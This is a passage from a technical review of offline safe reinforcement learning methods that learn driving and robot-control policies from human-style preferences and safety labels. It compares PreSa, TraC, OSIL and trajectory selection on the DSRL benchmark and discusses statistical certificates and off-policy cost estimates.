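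The condition can reject a policy that behaves exactly like the safe drivers. In the steering example, copying the safe driver gives a probability of 0.78, below the required 0.95. The gap between the two scores grows in proportion to how far left the policy steers, and it keeps growing past the safe driver's action. To meet the condition, the policy must steer at least 0.23 to the left, more than twice as far as the safe driver. With the SafetyGymnasium settings, where $\beta$ is 0.2, it must steer at least 0.86 to the left. The condition is easier to meet when the actions of safe and unsafe drivers differ more than they do here.

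At 0.23, the safe segment's score has fallen to −0.44, so the safe driver's actions are less probable than under the reference policy. The segment still counts as a gain because the average score has fallen further, to −3.39. KTO's rule that the reference point cannot be negative would reveal the problem, because the safe segment's correct label would then get a probability of only 0.39. An imitation term would also counteract this drift, but PreSa uses imitation only before the main training, to produce the reference policy from all the segments.

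Scoring single segments doesn't solve the problem of different starting states. In the earlier example, the careless suburban drive had a cost of 8 and the faultless city drive had a cost of 12. With a budget of 10, PreSa would make the careless actions more probable and the faultless ones less probable.

### Results on DSRL

The evidence for PreSa comes from all 38 DSRL tasks and a small driving study with human judges. For each DSRL task, Gong and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of segments and trained policies with three budgets and three random seeds. They based the reward preferences on the recorded rewards, although CPL's loss assumes that judges compare regret.

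They labelled a segment safe if its total cost was within the budget scaled to its length. With a budget of 20 for 1,000 steps, the limit for a 64-step segment is 1.28, so two seconds of speeding, each with a cost of 1, make it unsafe. If every segment of a drive stays within its share, the whole drive is within budget. But a drive within budget can still contain unsafe segments, so these labels are stricter than labels on whole drives.

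The table compares PreSa with three other methods. BC-Safe clones whole trajectories that stayed within budget, and BC-Safe-Seg clones only the safe segments. The control version of Safe RLHF fits reward and cost models to the judgments. It then trains a constrained decision transformer, a sequence model that takes a target reward and cost as inputs. Each cell gives average normalised reward, then cost.

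| | PreSa | BC-Safe | BC-Safe-Seg | Safe RLHF with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.25, 1.23 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.38, 1.34 | 0.32, 1.70 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.41, 0.81 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.53, 2.11 | 0.59, 1.49 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.32, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.10, 0.17 | 0.37, 1.25 |
| Tasks over budget, of 38 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 26 |

PreSa was much safer than the version of Safe RLHF adapted to control, probably in part because that version relied on fitted reward and cost models. When the same kind of transformer was given the true rewards and costs, its average costs in the three suites were 1.06, 1.04 and 0.80, well below the 1.70, 1.49 and 1.25 with fitted ones. This supports Gong and colleagues' argument that errors in fitted models carry over into the policy.

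PreSa compares less favourably with BC-Safe. It earned almost twice the reward on MetaDrive at a slightly lower cost, but it had lower reward and higher cost on SafetyGymnasium, and lower reward at about the same cost on BulletSafetyGym. In their conference abstract, Gong and colleagues say that PreSa matches or exceeds the safety of methods with access to true costs. They count BC-Safe among those methods, but it needs only a yes-or-no label for each trajectory. DSRL has about 2,000 trajectories per task, so BC-Safe uses about 2,000 labels, while PreSa uses 20,000 labels and 10,000 comparisons. However, a whole trajectory takes longer to watch than a segment.

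PreSa's worst failures were on two speed-limit tasks, with normalised costs of 5.89 on Hopper and 4.11 on HalfCheetah. Cloning the safe segments gave costs of 0.64 and 0.54, with higher rewards. PREFINE met its budgets on both tasks, but it learned from selected high-reward trajectories, so the results are not directly comparable. PreSa also exceeded the budget on Swimmer (1.96), two button-pressing tasks with a car (1.87 and 1.27), and two circling tasks, one with a car (2.86) and one with an ant-like robot (3.78).

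The paper's main results table leaves out several of these failures. It covers ten "representative" SafetyGymnasium tasks, on which PreSa's average cost was 0.78. Over all 21 tasks, the average was 1.23, which is over budget.

On some tasks, PreSa was safe but earned very little reward. On the car-circling task in BulletSafetyGym, it had a reward of 0.08 and a cost of 0.91, compared with 0.50 and 0.84 for BC-Safe. On BallCircle, it used only 3 per cent of its budget and earned less than half of BC-Safe's reward. Its policy for the circling car in SafetyGymnasium was unsafe and slow. Its reward of −0.26 means it earned less than any recorded trajectory.

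On DroneCircle, PreSa's normalised cost averaged 0.72, but it was 1.34 at the strictest budget of 10. The total cost was between 11 and 13 at every budget, so raising the budget from 10 to 40 had almost no effect on the policy. Only about 1,100 of the 20,000 safety labels differed between those two budgets.

### Segment length, label errors and other settings

On the seven BulletSafetyGym tasks that Gong and colleagues tested at every length, increasing segments from 32 to 64 steps reduced the average cost from 1.05 to 0.91, but increasing them to 128 only reduced it to 0.90. As segments got longer, cost fell from 0.99 to 0.32 on DroneCircle but rose from 0.79 to 1.26 on AntRun. A longer segment contains more evidence about the agent's behaviour, but its label is less informative about which action made it unsafe.

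PreSa tolerated some random label errors. Gong and colleagues flipped 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the safety labels on four BulletSafetyGym tasks:

| Normalised cost of PreSa | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| BallCircle | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| DroneRun | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| DroneCircle | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

Errors in the reward preferences mostly affected reward. With 30 per cent of the preferences flipped, all four policies stayed within budget, but the reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.18. Random errors are probably easier to handle than human ones. If judges consistently overlook cars approaching from behind, additional labels will contain the same mistake.

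The results also vary in ways that label quality cannot explain. On DroneRun, cloning the safe segments gave a cost of 5.97 with perfect labels but only 0.60 when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. With three seeds per budget, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

PreSa was more sensitive to its own settings. Gong and colleagues varied four of them: the temperature $\alpha$ in the preference loss, the temperature $\beta$ in the segment score, the balance between safe and unsafe segments, and $\delta$. They call the method robust to the temperatures, but each of the 13 alternative values they tried across the four settings raised the average BulletSafetyGym cost above 1. For example, lowering $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.85 raised the cost from 0.81 to 1.68. No formula relates $\delta$ to cost, so finding a value that meets the budget requires measuring the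 cost of trained policies.

In another test, Gong and colleagues combined the safety and preference labels into one, marking a segment as good only if it was both safe and preferred. They then trained with the safety loss alone. Average reward fell to 0.03 in SafetyGymnasium, 0.23 in BulletSafetyGym and zero in MetaDrive.

They also removed every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe. If the other answer is safe, SafeDPO keeps such a pair but reverses its order. After this filtering, PreSa's average BulletSafetyGym reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and its cost rose to 1.77. Having fewer pairs does not explain the lost reward, since PreSa earned 0.42 with only 100 unfiltered pairs. Unsafe segments apparently contain useful information about how to do the task.

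### What the generalisation lemma covers

Gong and colleagues support PreSa with a lemma about new data. Let $\hat F(\pi)$ be the average of $\sigma(y\,u(\tau))$ over $N$ logged segments, and let $F(\pi)$ be its expected value over the distribution that produced them. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, every policy in the class satisfies

$$\big|F(\pi)-\hat F(\pi)\big|\le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2N}}$$

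The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the policies' scores can fit random labels, so it is larger for more flexible networks. For 20,000 segments and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 0.01. If $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is also small, a policy that classifies the logged segments well will classify new segments from the same source about equally well.

The proof uses standard steps, but its assumptions only partly match the experiments. It assumes the segments are independent, whereas segments cut from one trajectory share a driver and a road. It also treats the reference point as fixed, although PreSa calculates it from the same data.

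A larger problem is that Gong and colleagues conclude from the lemma that a policy judged safe on the logged data by this measure "will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed". But $F(\pi)$ measures how well the policy's scores separate other drivers' safe and unsafe segments. It doesn't account for the states the new policy would visit or the cost it would incur there.

In the steering example, a policy that always steers fully left puts the safe segment 12.8 above the reference point and the unsafe one 12.8 below. It classifies both almost perfectly, and the lemma would extend this result to new segments from the same drivers, but the car would still swerve across the road. More data would make the estimate of $F(\pi)$ more precise but would not show where the car goes.

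A guarantee of safe deployment would need a further argument connecting accurate classification to low cost in the states the new policy visits. Researchers could at least test for this connection on the benchmark by comparing each trained policy's accuracy on held-out segments with its cost in the simulator, starting with the seven tasks on which PreSa exceeded the budget.

### Related methods with other signals

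*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2024) introduced TraC, an earlier method that uses almost the same score when the total reward and cost of each trajectory are known. TraC labels the safe trajectories with the highest rewards as desirable. It labels all the unsafe trajectories as undesirable, along with the slower half of the safe ones in SafetyGymnasium. It then trains the policy to give desirable trajectories high scores and undesirable ones low scores, using a logarithmic loss so that badly misclassified trajectories keep their influence on training.

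On the same 38 tasks, TraC had average rewards of 0.40 in SafetyGymnasium, 0.61 in BulletSafetyGym and 0.53 in MetaDrive, with average costs of 0.92, 0.52 and 0.55. It exceeded the cost budget on four tasks. Its rewards were higher than PreSa's and BC-Safe's in every suite. Part of its lead over BC-Safe may come from copying only the faster safe trajectories. In a test on three tasks, training on the desirable set alone gave high reward at fairly low cost, and adding the undesirable set gave the best results.

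OSIL, by Burnwal and colleagues, needs much less labelling. It starts with a few trajectories known to have high costs and a large unlabelled set with high rewards and mixed costs. It fits a cost model by assuming that every labelled trajectory has a higher cost than every unlabelled one, which is sometimes false but should hold on average. Unlike PreSa and TraC, OSIL then estimates the long-term cost of each action, assuming the policy chooses all later actions. It trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled set, with a penalty on this estimated cost.

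Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six DSRL tasks. They measured cost on a scale where 0 is the cost of a constrained decision transformer trained with true rewards and costs, and 1 is the highest possible cost. On average, OSIL improved on the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. On one navigation task, it remained the best method with as few as five labelled trajectories, although its results worsened as the number fell.

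*SafeMIL* (2025), a related method from Burnwal's group, uses the same two kinds of data. It learns a cost function by assuming that the labelled trajectories have a higher average cost than the unlabelled ones, then uses it to identify safer behaviour for the policy to learn from. SafeMIL also produced safer policies on constrained benchmarks.

OSIL's derivation starts from a cost budget, but its final training loss does not include one. Its cost model learns only from comparisons, which cannot determine where a budget falls on the learned cost scale. OSIL can therefore make a policy safer without establishing whether the policy meets the budget.

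## Experiments with the true cost known, and a guarantee on the training data

OSIL lacks a link to a budget, which Haroon and Fleming supply with a few safety labels. They rank recorded trajectories using comparisons between segments, keep the highest-ranked ones, and use the labels to check them. Because DSRL records the true cost, they could also replace learned scores with exact costs and see which failures remained. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether preference methods for control fail because of poor labels.

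### Ranking whole trajectories

For each task, Haroon and Fleming drew 1,000 pairs of 30-step segments and marked the one with the lower total cost as safer. They trained three neural networks to give every state a safety score, fitting the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model on each segment's summed scores. A trajectory's score is the average over all its states and all three networks. The method keeps the highest-scoring trajectories and trains a policy by cloning them, so the comparisons affect the policy only through this choice of data.

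Averaging over a trajectory hides errors in the scores of single states. The comparisons constrain only sums, so scores that are too high in one state and too low in another can still fit them perfectly. The 1,000 pairs also covered only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of the recorded states. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the training from different random starts, the top 1 per cent of transitions overlapped by as little as 39 per cent on some tasks. The summed scores were more reliable and ranked 80 to 100 per cent of held-out segment pairs correctly.

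However, those pairs were easier than most to compare, because one segment came from a trajectory in the lowest-cost quarter of the data and the other from one in the highest-cost quarter. Choosing pairs this way requires a rough idea of every trajectory's total cost, which the method is supposed to do without. A company with no cost function would have to pick segments at random, and more of its comparisons would be between segments with similar costs.

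### Exact costs in a method that reweights single steps

The usual alternative to selecting trajectories is to clone all the data but give some actions more weight. Advantage-weighted regression weights each recorded action by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is its estimated advantage. DPO's optimal policy similarly multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward. If the score depends only on the state, an action has a high advantage when it leads to a state with a better score.

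Haroon and Fleming ran this method on nine tasks with three different scores: the score learned from comparisons, the exact cost of each step, and the exact discounted cost from each step to the end of the recorded trajectory. The table gives the average total cost of the resulting policies. The budget is 20 for the first five tasks, which have speed limits, and 25 for the other four, in which a robot steers around hazards to a goal.

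| Task | Cloning everything | Reweighting, learned score | Reweighting, exact step cost | Reweighting, exact later cost | Selecting trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 106 | 0 | 235 | 297 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 7 | 24 | 50 | 1 |
| Ant | 175 | 0 | 169 | 251 | 1 |
| Hopper | 131 | 18 | 85 | 64 | 3 |
| Swimmer | 92 | 1 | 19 | 56 | 59 |
| CarGoal1 | 22 | 14 | 23 | 19 | 8 |
| CarGoal2 | 38 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 19 |
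| PointGoal1 | 37 | 22 | 35 | 33 | 9 |
| PointGoal2 | 77 | 50 | 84 | 74 | 21 |
| Tasks within budget | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Both exact scores did worse than the learned one on every task. On HalfCheetah, they led to more than twice the cost of cloning everything. Human labels can't be more accurate than the true cost, so better labels alone would not fix this method.

The exact step cost is zero until a violation occurs, so it does not reward slowing down a few seconds earlier. The learned score falls gradually as a violation approaches, because the network spreads the effect of each costly event to similar states. Haroon and Fleming conclude that this spreading provides useful information that the exact cost lacks. The exact later cost includes what happened after the old driver's choices, but the new policy may act differently from that point.

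The learned score's seven successes are less impressive than they look, because a robot can stay under a speed limit by hardly moving. On HalfCheetah, the learned score's policy earned a reward of 544, compared with 2,596 for cloning everything and 2,124 for selecting trajectories. On Hopper, it earned 76, compared with 993 and 998.

Haroon and Fleming also tried other settings, and before one set of tests they predicted in writing that none would bring reweighting within budget on CarGoal2, PointGoal1 or PointGoal2. They were right about CarGoal2 and PointGoal2. On PointGoal1, sharper weights brought the cost within budget, at 16.4, but the reward was more than a third lower than with the mildest weights. In a separate test, they applied reweighting to a policy cloned only from trajectories that were truly within budget. Reweighting pushed the policy over budget on five of the seven tasks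 where it had been safe, so unsafe training data cannot be the whole explanation.

One control did considerably better and is closer to what Verma and colleagues attempt with PREFINE. Haroon and Fleming used the exact later costs to train a function that scores actions, then compared alternative actions in the same state using a learned model of the environment. This version met the budget on five of the nine tasks, including four of the five with speed limits. On Ant it had a cost of 5 and a reward of 2,881, about the same reward as cloning everything. It still failed on CarGoal2, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, with costs of 39, 32 and 50. Comparing actions can therefore work, at least for keeping to a speed limit, when the comparison accounts for what happens after each action. Steering around hazards remained too hard even with exact costs.

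### Why whole trajectories might matter

Haroon and Fleming explain this result by arguing that safe behaviour extends over many steps. To avoid an obstacle, a car has to begin turning early, hold the turn and then straighten up. If training takes the first part from one drive and the last part from another, the result may be a manoeuvre no recorded driver made. Keeping or discarding whole drives preserves the sequence.

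They use a simple example to prove that this can happen. Suppose a car passes a series of points, and at each one the driver either drives safely or takes a risk. Taking a risk costs 1 and the budget is 0, so one risk anywhere makes the drive unsafe. A fifth of the logged drives come from a driver who never takes risks. In the rest, the driver has a 70 per cent chance of driving safely at each point, regardless of what happened before. Overall, 76 per cent of the recorded actions are safe.

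A policy that clones everything is safe 76 per cent of the time at each point, and its chance of completing 100 points without a risk is about one in a trillion. Giving safe actions 20 times the weight of risky ones raises the figure at each point to

$$\frac{0.76\times20}{0.76\times20+0.24}\approx98.4\text{ per cent}$$

The chance of a clean drive is then 21 per cent over 100 points, but only about one in 6 million over 1,000. Cloning only the drives with no cost gives a policy that never takes a risk, however long the road is.

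Reweighting fails here because a fixed weight is too weak for a long drive, not because its information is wrong. For a drive of 1,000 points to be safe 90 per cent of the time, safe actions would need about 3,000 times the weight of risky ones, and the required ratio grows in proportion to the length of the drive. Weights that large can make training unstable, so practitioners cap them, and Haroon and Fleming used a cap of 20.

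The example also favours selection because it includes a driver who is always safe. If every driver took one risk, each at a different point, there would be no completely safe drive to select. A method that weights single steps strongly enough could still learn to be safe by combining the safe parts of different drives. Selection therefore depends on the logs containing some drives that are safe from start to finish. In these datasets, between 9 and 52 per cent of the trajectories are within budget.

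### The 15-task comparison

The main comparison covers the five speed-limit tasks and ten navigation tasks. All the methods used the same datasets, and Haroon and Fleming trained the competing methods themselves. The average normalised costs below come from their results for each task.

| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget, of 15 | Mean normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting trajectories | 1,000 comparisons and 200 trajectory labels | 12 | 0.86 |
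| Cloning all the truly safe trajectories | A label on every trajectory | 12 | 0.78 |
| Selecting trajectories with a classifier | 200 trajectory labels | 11 | 0.80 |
| Constrained decision transformer | The cost of every step | 5 | 1.90 |
| Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) | The same 1,000 comparisons | 4 | 2.47 |
| Cloning the truly safe segments | A label on every segment | 2 | 2.53 |
| Cloning everything | None | 2 | 3.57 |

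The methods that select whole trajectories by safety did much better than the rest, although some of the others had far more information. The constrained decision transformer was given the true cost of every step and still exceeded the budget on ten tasks. When Haroon and Fleming also tried target costs below the budget and chose the best target for each task, the number of tasks within budget rose to seven. On the eight goal and button navigation tasks, it exceeded the budget at every target down to a fifth of the budget. On CarGoal1, its cost stayed near 40 whether the target was 5 or 25.

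Even with perfect labels, cloning safe segments failed on every task except HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the normalised costs were 0.56 and 0.73. A segment can be safe because it ends just before the robot reaches a hazard, and a policy that clones it learns to drive towards the hazard.

The comparisons contributed little. A classifier trained on only the 200 safety labels selected trajectories almost as well, and with 400 labels it stayed within budget on 13 tasks. Which tasks it solved depended on which trajectories were labeled. Giving the same model the exact total cost of those 200 trajectories, instead of a yes-or-no label, raised the number of tasks solved from 11 to 12, a difference no larger than the variation between draws. In these simulators, safe and unsafe trajectories apparently differ in a few easily measured ways, such as speed. Judgments about overtaking or driving through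 a crowd may be harder to learn from so few labels.

Selecting trajectories often reduced the reward. On PointGoal1, the reward was 7.2, compared with 17.5 for cloning everything. On PointButton1, the policy stayed within budget but achieved almost nothing, with a reward of −0.10 compared with 7.45 for cloning everything. Wherever the decision transformer was safe, it earned more than trajectory selection. On most tasks the safety score falls as reward rises, so the selected trajectories tend to be the slower ones.

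Ranking trajectories by safety could cause another problem on real roads, where drives begin in different places. The selected trajectories might be mostly trips across empty suburbs, leaving the clone few examples of careful driving in a crowded city.

### Implications for direct preference methods

CPL and trajectory selection differed only in how they used the same comparisons. CPL trained the policy on them directly. For trajectory selection, Haroon and Fleming kept the top quarter of trajectories by learned score, without using any safety labels, and the policy cloned from them was within budget on ten tasks. The comparisons therefore contained enough information for a safe policy on at least ten tasks, but CPL found one on four.

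This result is evidence against training a control policy directly on comparisons between segments, but the test put CPL at a disadvantage. Hejna and colleagues used 10,000 or more comparisons in their main experiments, at least ten times as many as this test used. Their theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons from a judge whose preferences follow regret, whereas the labels here came from summed costs. CPL might do better with more data or with labels that account for later consequences.

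The choice of data mattered even for CPL. Haroon and Fleming retrained it on trajectories that had passed their safety check, using new pairs drawn from that selection. Its cost on PointGoal1 fell from 41 to 10, and all 27 runs on HalfCheetah, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 were within budget. But on Walker2d, its cost rose from 17 to 51 with the main selection, probably because that selection contained only about a fifth as much data.

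The decision transformer improved more consistently, staying within budget in all 36 runs on the selected data across four tasks. On CarGoal1 its cost fell from 37 to 7, but its reward also fell from 26.1 to 7.5. Filtering the data can therefore make a method safe when none of the method's own settings does, though it may remove much of the behaviour that earned the reward.

Haroon and Fleming did not test PREFINE, and their results for CPL do not apply to it. PREFINE's per-action loss includes an imitation term that clones 100 whole trajectories that stay within the budget, so in this respect it is closer to trajectory selection than to CPL. Most of PREFINE's safety could plausibly come from this cloning, because the imitation term has a large weight. If so, PREFINE's good results are compatible with Haroon and Fleming's explanation.

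The two sets of scores are not directly comparable either, because Verma and colleagues report budgets of 30, 40 and 50, while Haroon and Fleming used 20 and 25 on the corresponding robot tasks. Haroon and Fleming's 15 main tasks and five further ones from BulletSafetyGym include counterparts of all 12 of PREFINE's tasks, so a direct test would be easy to arrange. PREFINE would be trained with the selected trajectories as its safe set and some of the rejected ones as its unsafe set, and the resulting policy would be compared with one trained by plain behavior cloning on the same selected trajectories. Any improvement would have to come from the preference part of the loss or the unsafe data.

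### A certificate for the training data

These results don't guarantee anything about a new dataset, so Haroon and Fleming add a statistical test of how many unsafe trajectories remain in the selection. Someone labels 200 randomly chosen trajectories as within or over budget. The method then looks for a selection in which at most 25 per cent of the trajectories are over budget, with at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection that exceeds that limit.

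Suppose a company has 2,000 recorded drives and ranks them by safety score. It first tests the top 15 per cent, or 300 drives. About 30 of the 200 labelled drives should fall in this group. The group meets the target if at most 75 of its drives are unsafe, so the test measures how surprising the labels would be if 76 were unsafe.

The labelled drives in the group are a random sample drawn without replacement, as if someone had taken 30 balls from an urn of 300. The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of finding $k$ or fewer unsafe drives among them:

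$$p=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{76}{i}\binom{224}{30-i}}{\binom{300}{30}}$$

| Unsafe drives among the 30 labelled | $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.028 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.080 | Pass |
| 5 | 0.177 | No certificate |

The group passes if $p$ is at most 0.10, so it can contain at most four unsafe drives among the 30, or 13 per cent. If it passes, the company tests the top 20 per cent in the same way, then the top 25 per cent, and so on. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last group that passed.

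Running many tests usually increases the chance of an error, but the fixed order prevents that here. The company can certify a bad group only if it passes the first group that is truly more than 25 per cent unsafe, and that test has at most a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. This holds even if the safety score is inaccurate, as long as the ranking was complete before anyone chose the 200 drives at random.

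The small sample makes the test strict. With 30 labelled drives, a group that is really 10 per cent unsafe passes 83 per cent of the time. A group that is 20 per cent unsafe also meets the target but passes only 24 per cent of the time.

Haroon and Fleming obtained certificates on four of the 15 tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. On the other 11, the method keeps a cautious selection and marks it as uncertified. Eight of the 12 tasks within budget are uncertified, so the certificate does not explain most of the method's success.

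Even the four certificates depended partly on luck. When Haroon and Fleming simulated thousands of new random samples, PointGoal1 earned a certificate 65 per cent of the time, Walker2d 49 per cent, CarGoal1 33 per cent and HalfCheetah 24 per cent. Across all 15 tasks, a round of labelling would earn about two certificates on average. More labels would help on some tasks; PointGoal1, for example, would need about 360 for a 90 per cent chance of a certificate. Extra labels cannot help on tasks where every candidate group is more than 25 per cent unsafe, because no group qualifies.

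The 10 per cent limit applies to the chance that the method issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong, so more than 10 per cent of the certificates it issues can be wrong. On HalfCheetah, about one certificate in five was wrong. On Ant, the method issued a certificate in only 25 of 6,000 simulated samples, and all 25 were wrong. A certificate is therefore more trustworthy on a task where the method would usually issue one. Haroon and Fleming show how to use the same labels to estimate how often it would do so, although the estimate is too high when certificates are rare.

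The guarantee also requires the 200 safety labels to be correct. Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30 per cent of the preference labels, and false certificates stayed within the 10 per cent limit because the safety labels were still exact. Errors in the safety labels would be more serious. Suppose 76 of the 300 drives in the example above are unsafe, but the labeller would miss half of them. Only 38 would look unsafe, and the chance of passing would rise from 8 to 67 per cent.

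### Safe data and unsafe policies

The certificate covers only the training data, and a policy trained on safe data can still be unsafe. The clearest example is Swimmer, which had no certificate and so used the cautious selection. Only 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories were over budget, below the 25 per cent target, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. A larger selection gave a policy with a cost of 14.6, which suggests that the smaller one had too little data for the policy to copy well.

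Cloning can produce an unsafe policy even when every training trajectory is safe. The policies cloned from all the truly safe trajectories had costs of 37 on Swimmer, 33 on PointButton2 and 44 on PointCircle2, all over budget. Conversely, a policy cloned from all the recorded CarRun trajectories had a cost of only 0.7, although more than half of those trajectories exceed the budget of 10.

Across 235 policies, a smaller share of unsafe trajectories in the training data usually meant lower cost, but that share explained only 41 per cent of the variation in cost after allowing for differences between tasks. PreSa's lemma does not guarantee that a new policy will be safe either, because it covers performance on logged segments and not in the states that the policy will visit.

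A standard result on imitation does connect the two. Let $\epsilon$ be the cloned policy's average error, measured as the total variation distance between its action probabilities and those in the selected data. If an episode has $T$ steps and each step costs at most $c_{\max}$, then

$$\text{cost of the clone}\le\text{cost of the behaviour it copies}+2T^2c_{\max}\,\epsilon$$

The bound includes the square of $T$ because small errors can lead to unfamiliar states and then to larger errors. With 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, an error of 1 per cent gives a bound of 20,000 on the extra cost, although the total cost cannot exceed 1,000. Guaranteeing an extra cost below 10 would require an error below 0.0005 per cent. Haroon and Fleming therefore say that the bound is far too loose to certify a policy.

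### Bounds from running the policy

A policy's cost is much easier to bound by running the policy. The policy is fixed after training, so each test episode is an independent sample of its behaviour. Haroon and Fleming computed 90 per cent confidence bounds on how often a policy goes over budget and on its average cost.

The first bound requires only a yes-or-no label for whether each episode exceeded the budget. Haroon and Fleming ran five trained policies per task for 100 episodes each and pooled the results. If none of a task's 500 episodes exceeds the budget, the true rate is at most about 0.5 per cent. Over all 15 tasks, at most 22.4 per cent of episodes exceeded the budget after trajectory selection, compared with 62.7 per cent after cloning all trajectories and 24.3 per cent after cloning only the truly safe ones.

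A policy can keep its average cost within the budget and still exceed the budget in many episodes. On PointGoal2, the policies from trajectory selection had an average cost of 20.8, within the budget of 25, but the bound allows up to 32 per cent of their episodes to exceed that budget. A company that wants nearly every journey to be safe would have to reject these policies.

Bounding the average takes many more episodes, because a rare episode could have a cost as high as 1,000. Haroon and Fleming used an empirical Bernstein bound, which adds an allowance for the observed variation and another for the largest possible cost. For $n$ episodes with costs between 0 and 1,000, the second allowance is

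$$\frac{7\times1000\times\ln 20}{3(n-1)}$$

With 100 episodes this is about 71, so the bound would exceed the budget even if every observed cost were zero. With 2,000 episodes it falls to 3.5. Haroon and Fleming ran 2,000 new episodes for each policy, and the bound was within budget for all five policies on ten of the 15 tasks.

PointCircle1 shows why each policy needs its own test. Its five policies came from the same dataset and method, with different random seeds. Three had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, within the budget of 25, but the other two had average costs of 27.6 and 59.1. Across all the tasks, the size of the selection and its share of unsafe trajectories were too weakly related to failure to identify the bad policies reliably.

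These bounds are the strongest guarantees in the study, but getting them requires running the policy, so the method is no longer offline. Although 2,000 episodes are easy to run in a simulator, on public roads the company would be exposing people to the policy to find out whether it is safe. The bound would also apply only to roads and traffic like those in the test.

### Estimating cost without running the policy

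Off-policy evaluation uses records of other policies to estimate how a new policy would perform. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a natural check before deployment, especially when it gives an interval instead of a single number. An interval for the policy's cost that lies entirely below the budget would support a trial, while a wide interval that includes the budget would mean the logs are not enough to tell whether the policy would stay within it.

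Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced a method for this called fitted Q evaluation. It trains a network to predict the total later cost of each action, assuming that the new policy makes all the choices afterwards:

1. Start with arbitrary predictions.
2. For each recorded step, find the action that the new policy would take in the next state, and look up its predicted later cost.
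3. Add the recorded cost of the step to that prediction, discounted slightly, and train the network to predict the sum.
4. Repeat until the predictions settle.

Suppose a recorded driver keeps speed while approaching a blind bend, at no immediate cost, and then fails to brake, at a cost of 10. The new policy would brake hard at the bend, and the network predicts a cost of 2 for that. The method uses the recorded approach but replaces the driver's later mistake with what the new policy would do, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it estimates the cost of keeping speed as 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. However, if no recorded driver braked at the bend, the prediction of 2 is a guess.

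In a simulated racing task with images as input, Le and colleagues used about 1,500 recorded trajectories to train a policy with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. Fitted Q evaluation estimated these two costs during training, and the final policy met both limits. Fitted Q evaluation was also much more accurate than three other methods on this task, and about as accurate as the best of them on a small grid world.

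Their theorem bounds the error of the estimate, provided the data cover the states and actions that the policy would reach and the network can represent the predictions. The bound multiplies the error of each fitting step by a number that depends on the discount factor. For a discount factor of 0.99, that number is about 995 before any penalty for poor coverage. Like the imitation bound, this one is more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for certifying a particular policy.

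Later work found that estimated costs can be too low or too high. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that offline data can lead to underestimates of a policy's cost, which may result in unsafe policies. To counter this, it trains several cost networks and adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average prediction. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) switches between trained policies according to predicted reward and cost. When it used fitted Q evaluation to predict cost, the predictions were often too high, so it kept choosing the most cautious action and earned little reward. The same technique worked well for reward, where predictions only had to rank actions correctly, but staying within a budget requires the predicted cost itself to be accurate.

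Fitted Q evaluation needs a numerical cost at every step, which preference methods are meant to avoid needing. A cost model fitted to people's judgments could supply these numbers, but it would add its own errors. Importance weighting can work with safety labels on whole drives. It gives each recorded drive more weight if the new policy is more likely to produce it than the old one was, then calculates the weighted share of drives that went over budget. Each weight is a product of probability ratios, one per step, so when drives are long, a few recordings can dominate the result. Calculating the weights also requires the old policy's action probabilities, which a log of human driving does not contain.

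*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped, and its own method covers only problems small enough to list in a table. Policies trained by trajectory selection may be easier to evaluate, because a policy that closely imitates recorded trajectories should mostly visit recorded states. Researchers could test this on Haroon and Fleming's 75 policies by estimating each policy's cost from the DSRL logs alone and comparing the estimates with the costs measured over 2,000 episodes. The most useful check would be whether the estimates identify the two unsafe policies on PointCircle1.

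## Evidence from human judges, robots and driving

Almost all the safety judgments in the experiments so far came from a recorded cost, but Gong and colleagues also tested PreSa with human judges on two tasks in a simple driving simulator. The car crosses an intersection in one task and makes a U-turn that involves changing lanes in the other. In both, it must reach its destination as quickly as possible without hitting anything.

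### PreSa with human labels

Gong and colleagues trained a group of policies with different cost functions and saved copies at various stages of training, which gave them a mixture of good and bad driving. They drew pairs of segments from recordings of this driving. For each pair, people chose the segment that did the task better, marked each segment as safe or unsafe, and chose the segment that was better overall, counting both speed and safety. People made each type of judgment in a separate session, with the pairs in a new random order, so that their earlier answers would influence them less.

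PreSa learned from the task preferences and the safety labels, while Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) learned from the overall preferences alone. The third method was the control version of Safe RLHF. All three trained on recorded data, and their policies then drove in the simulator. Human evaluators judged the drives in random order without knowing which method produced each one.

| | PreSa | CPL on overall preferences | Safe RLHF with transformer |
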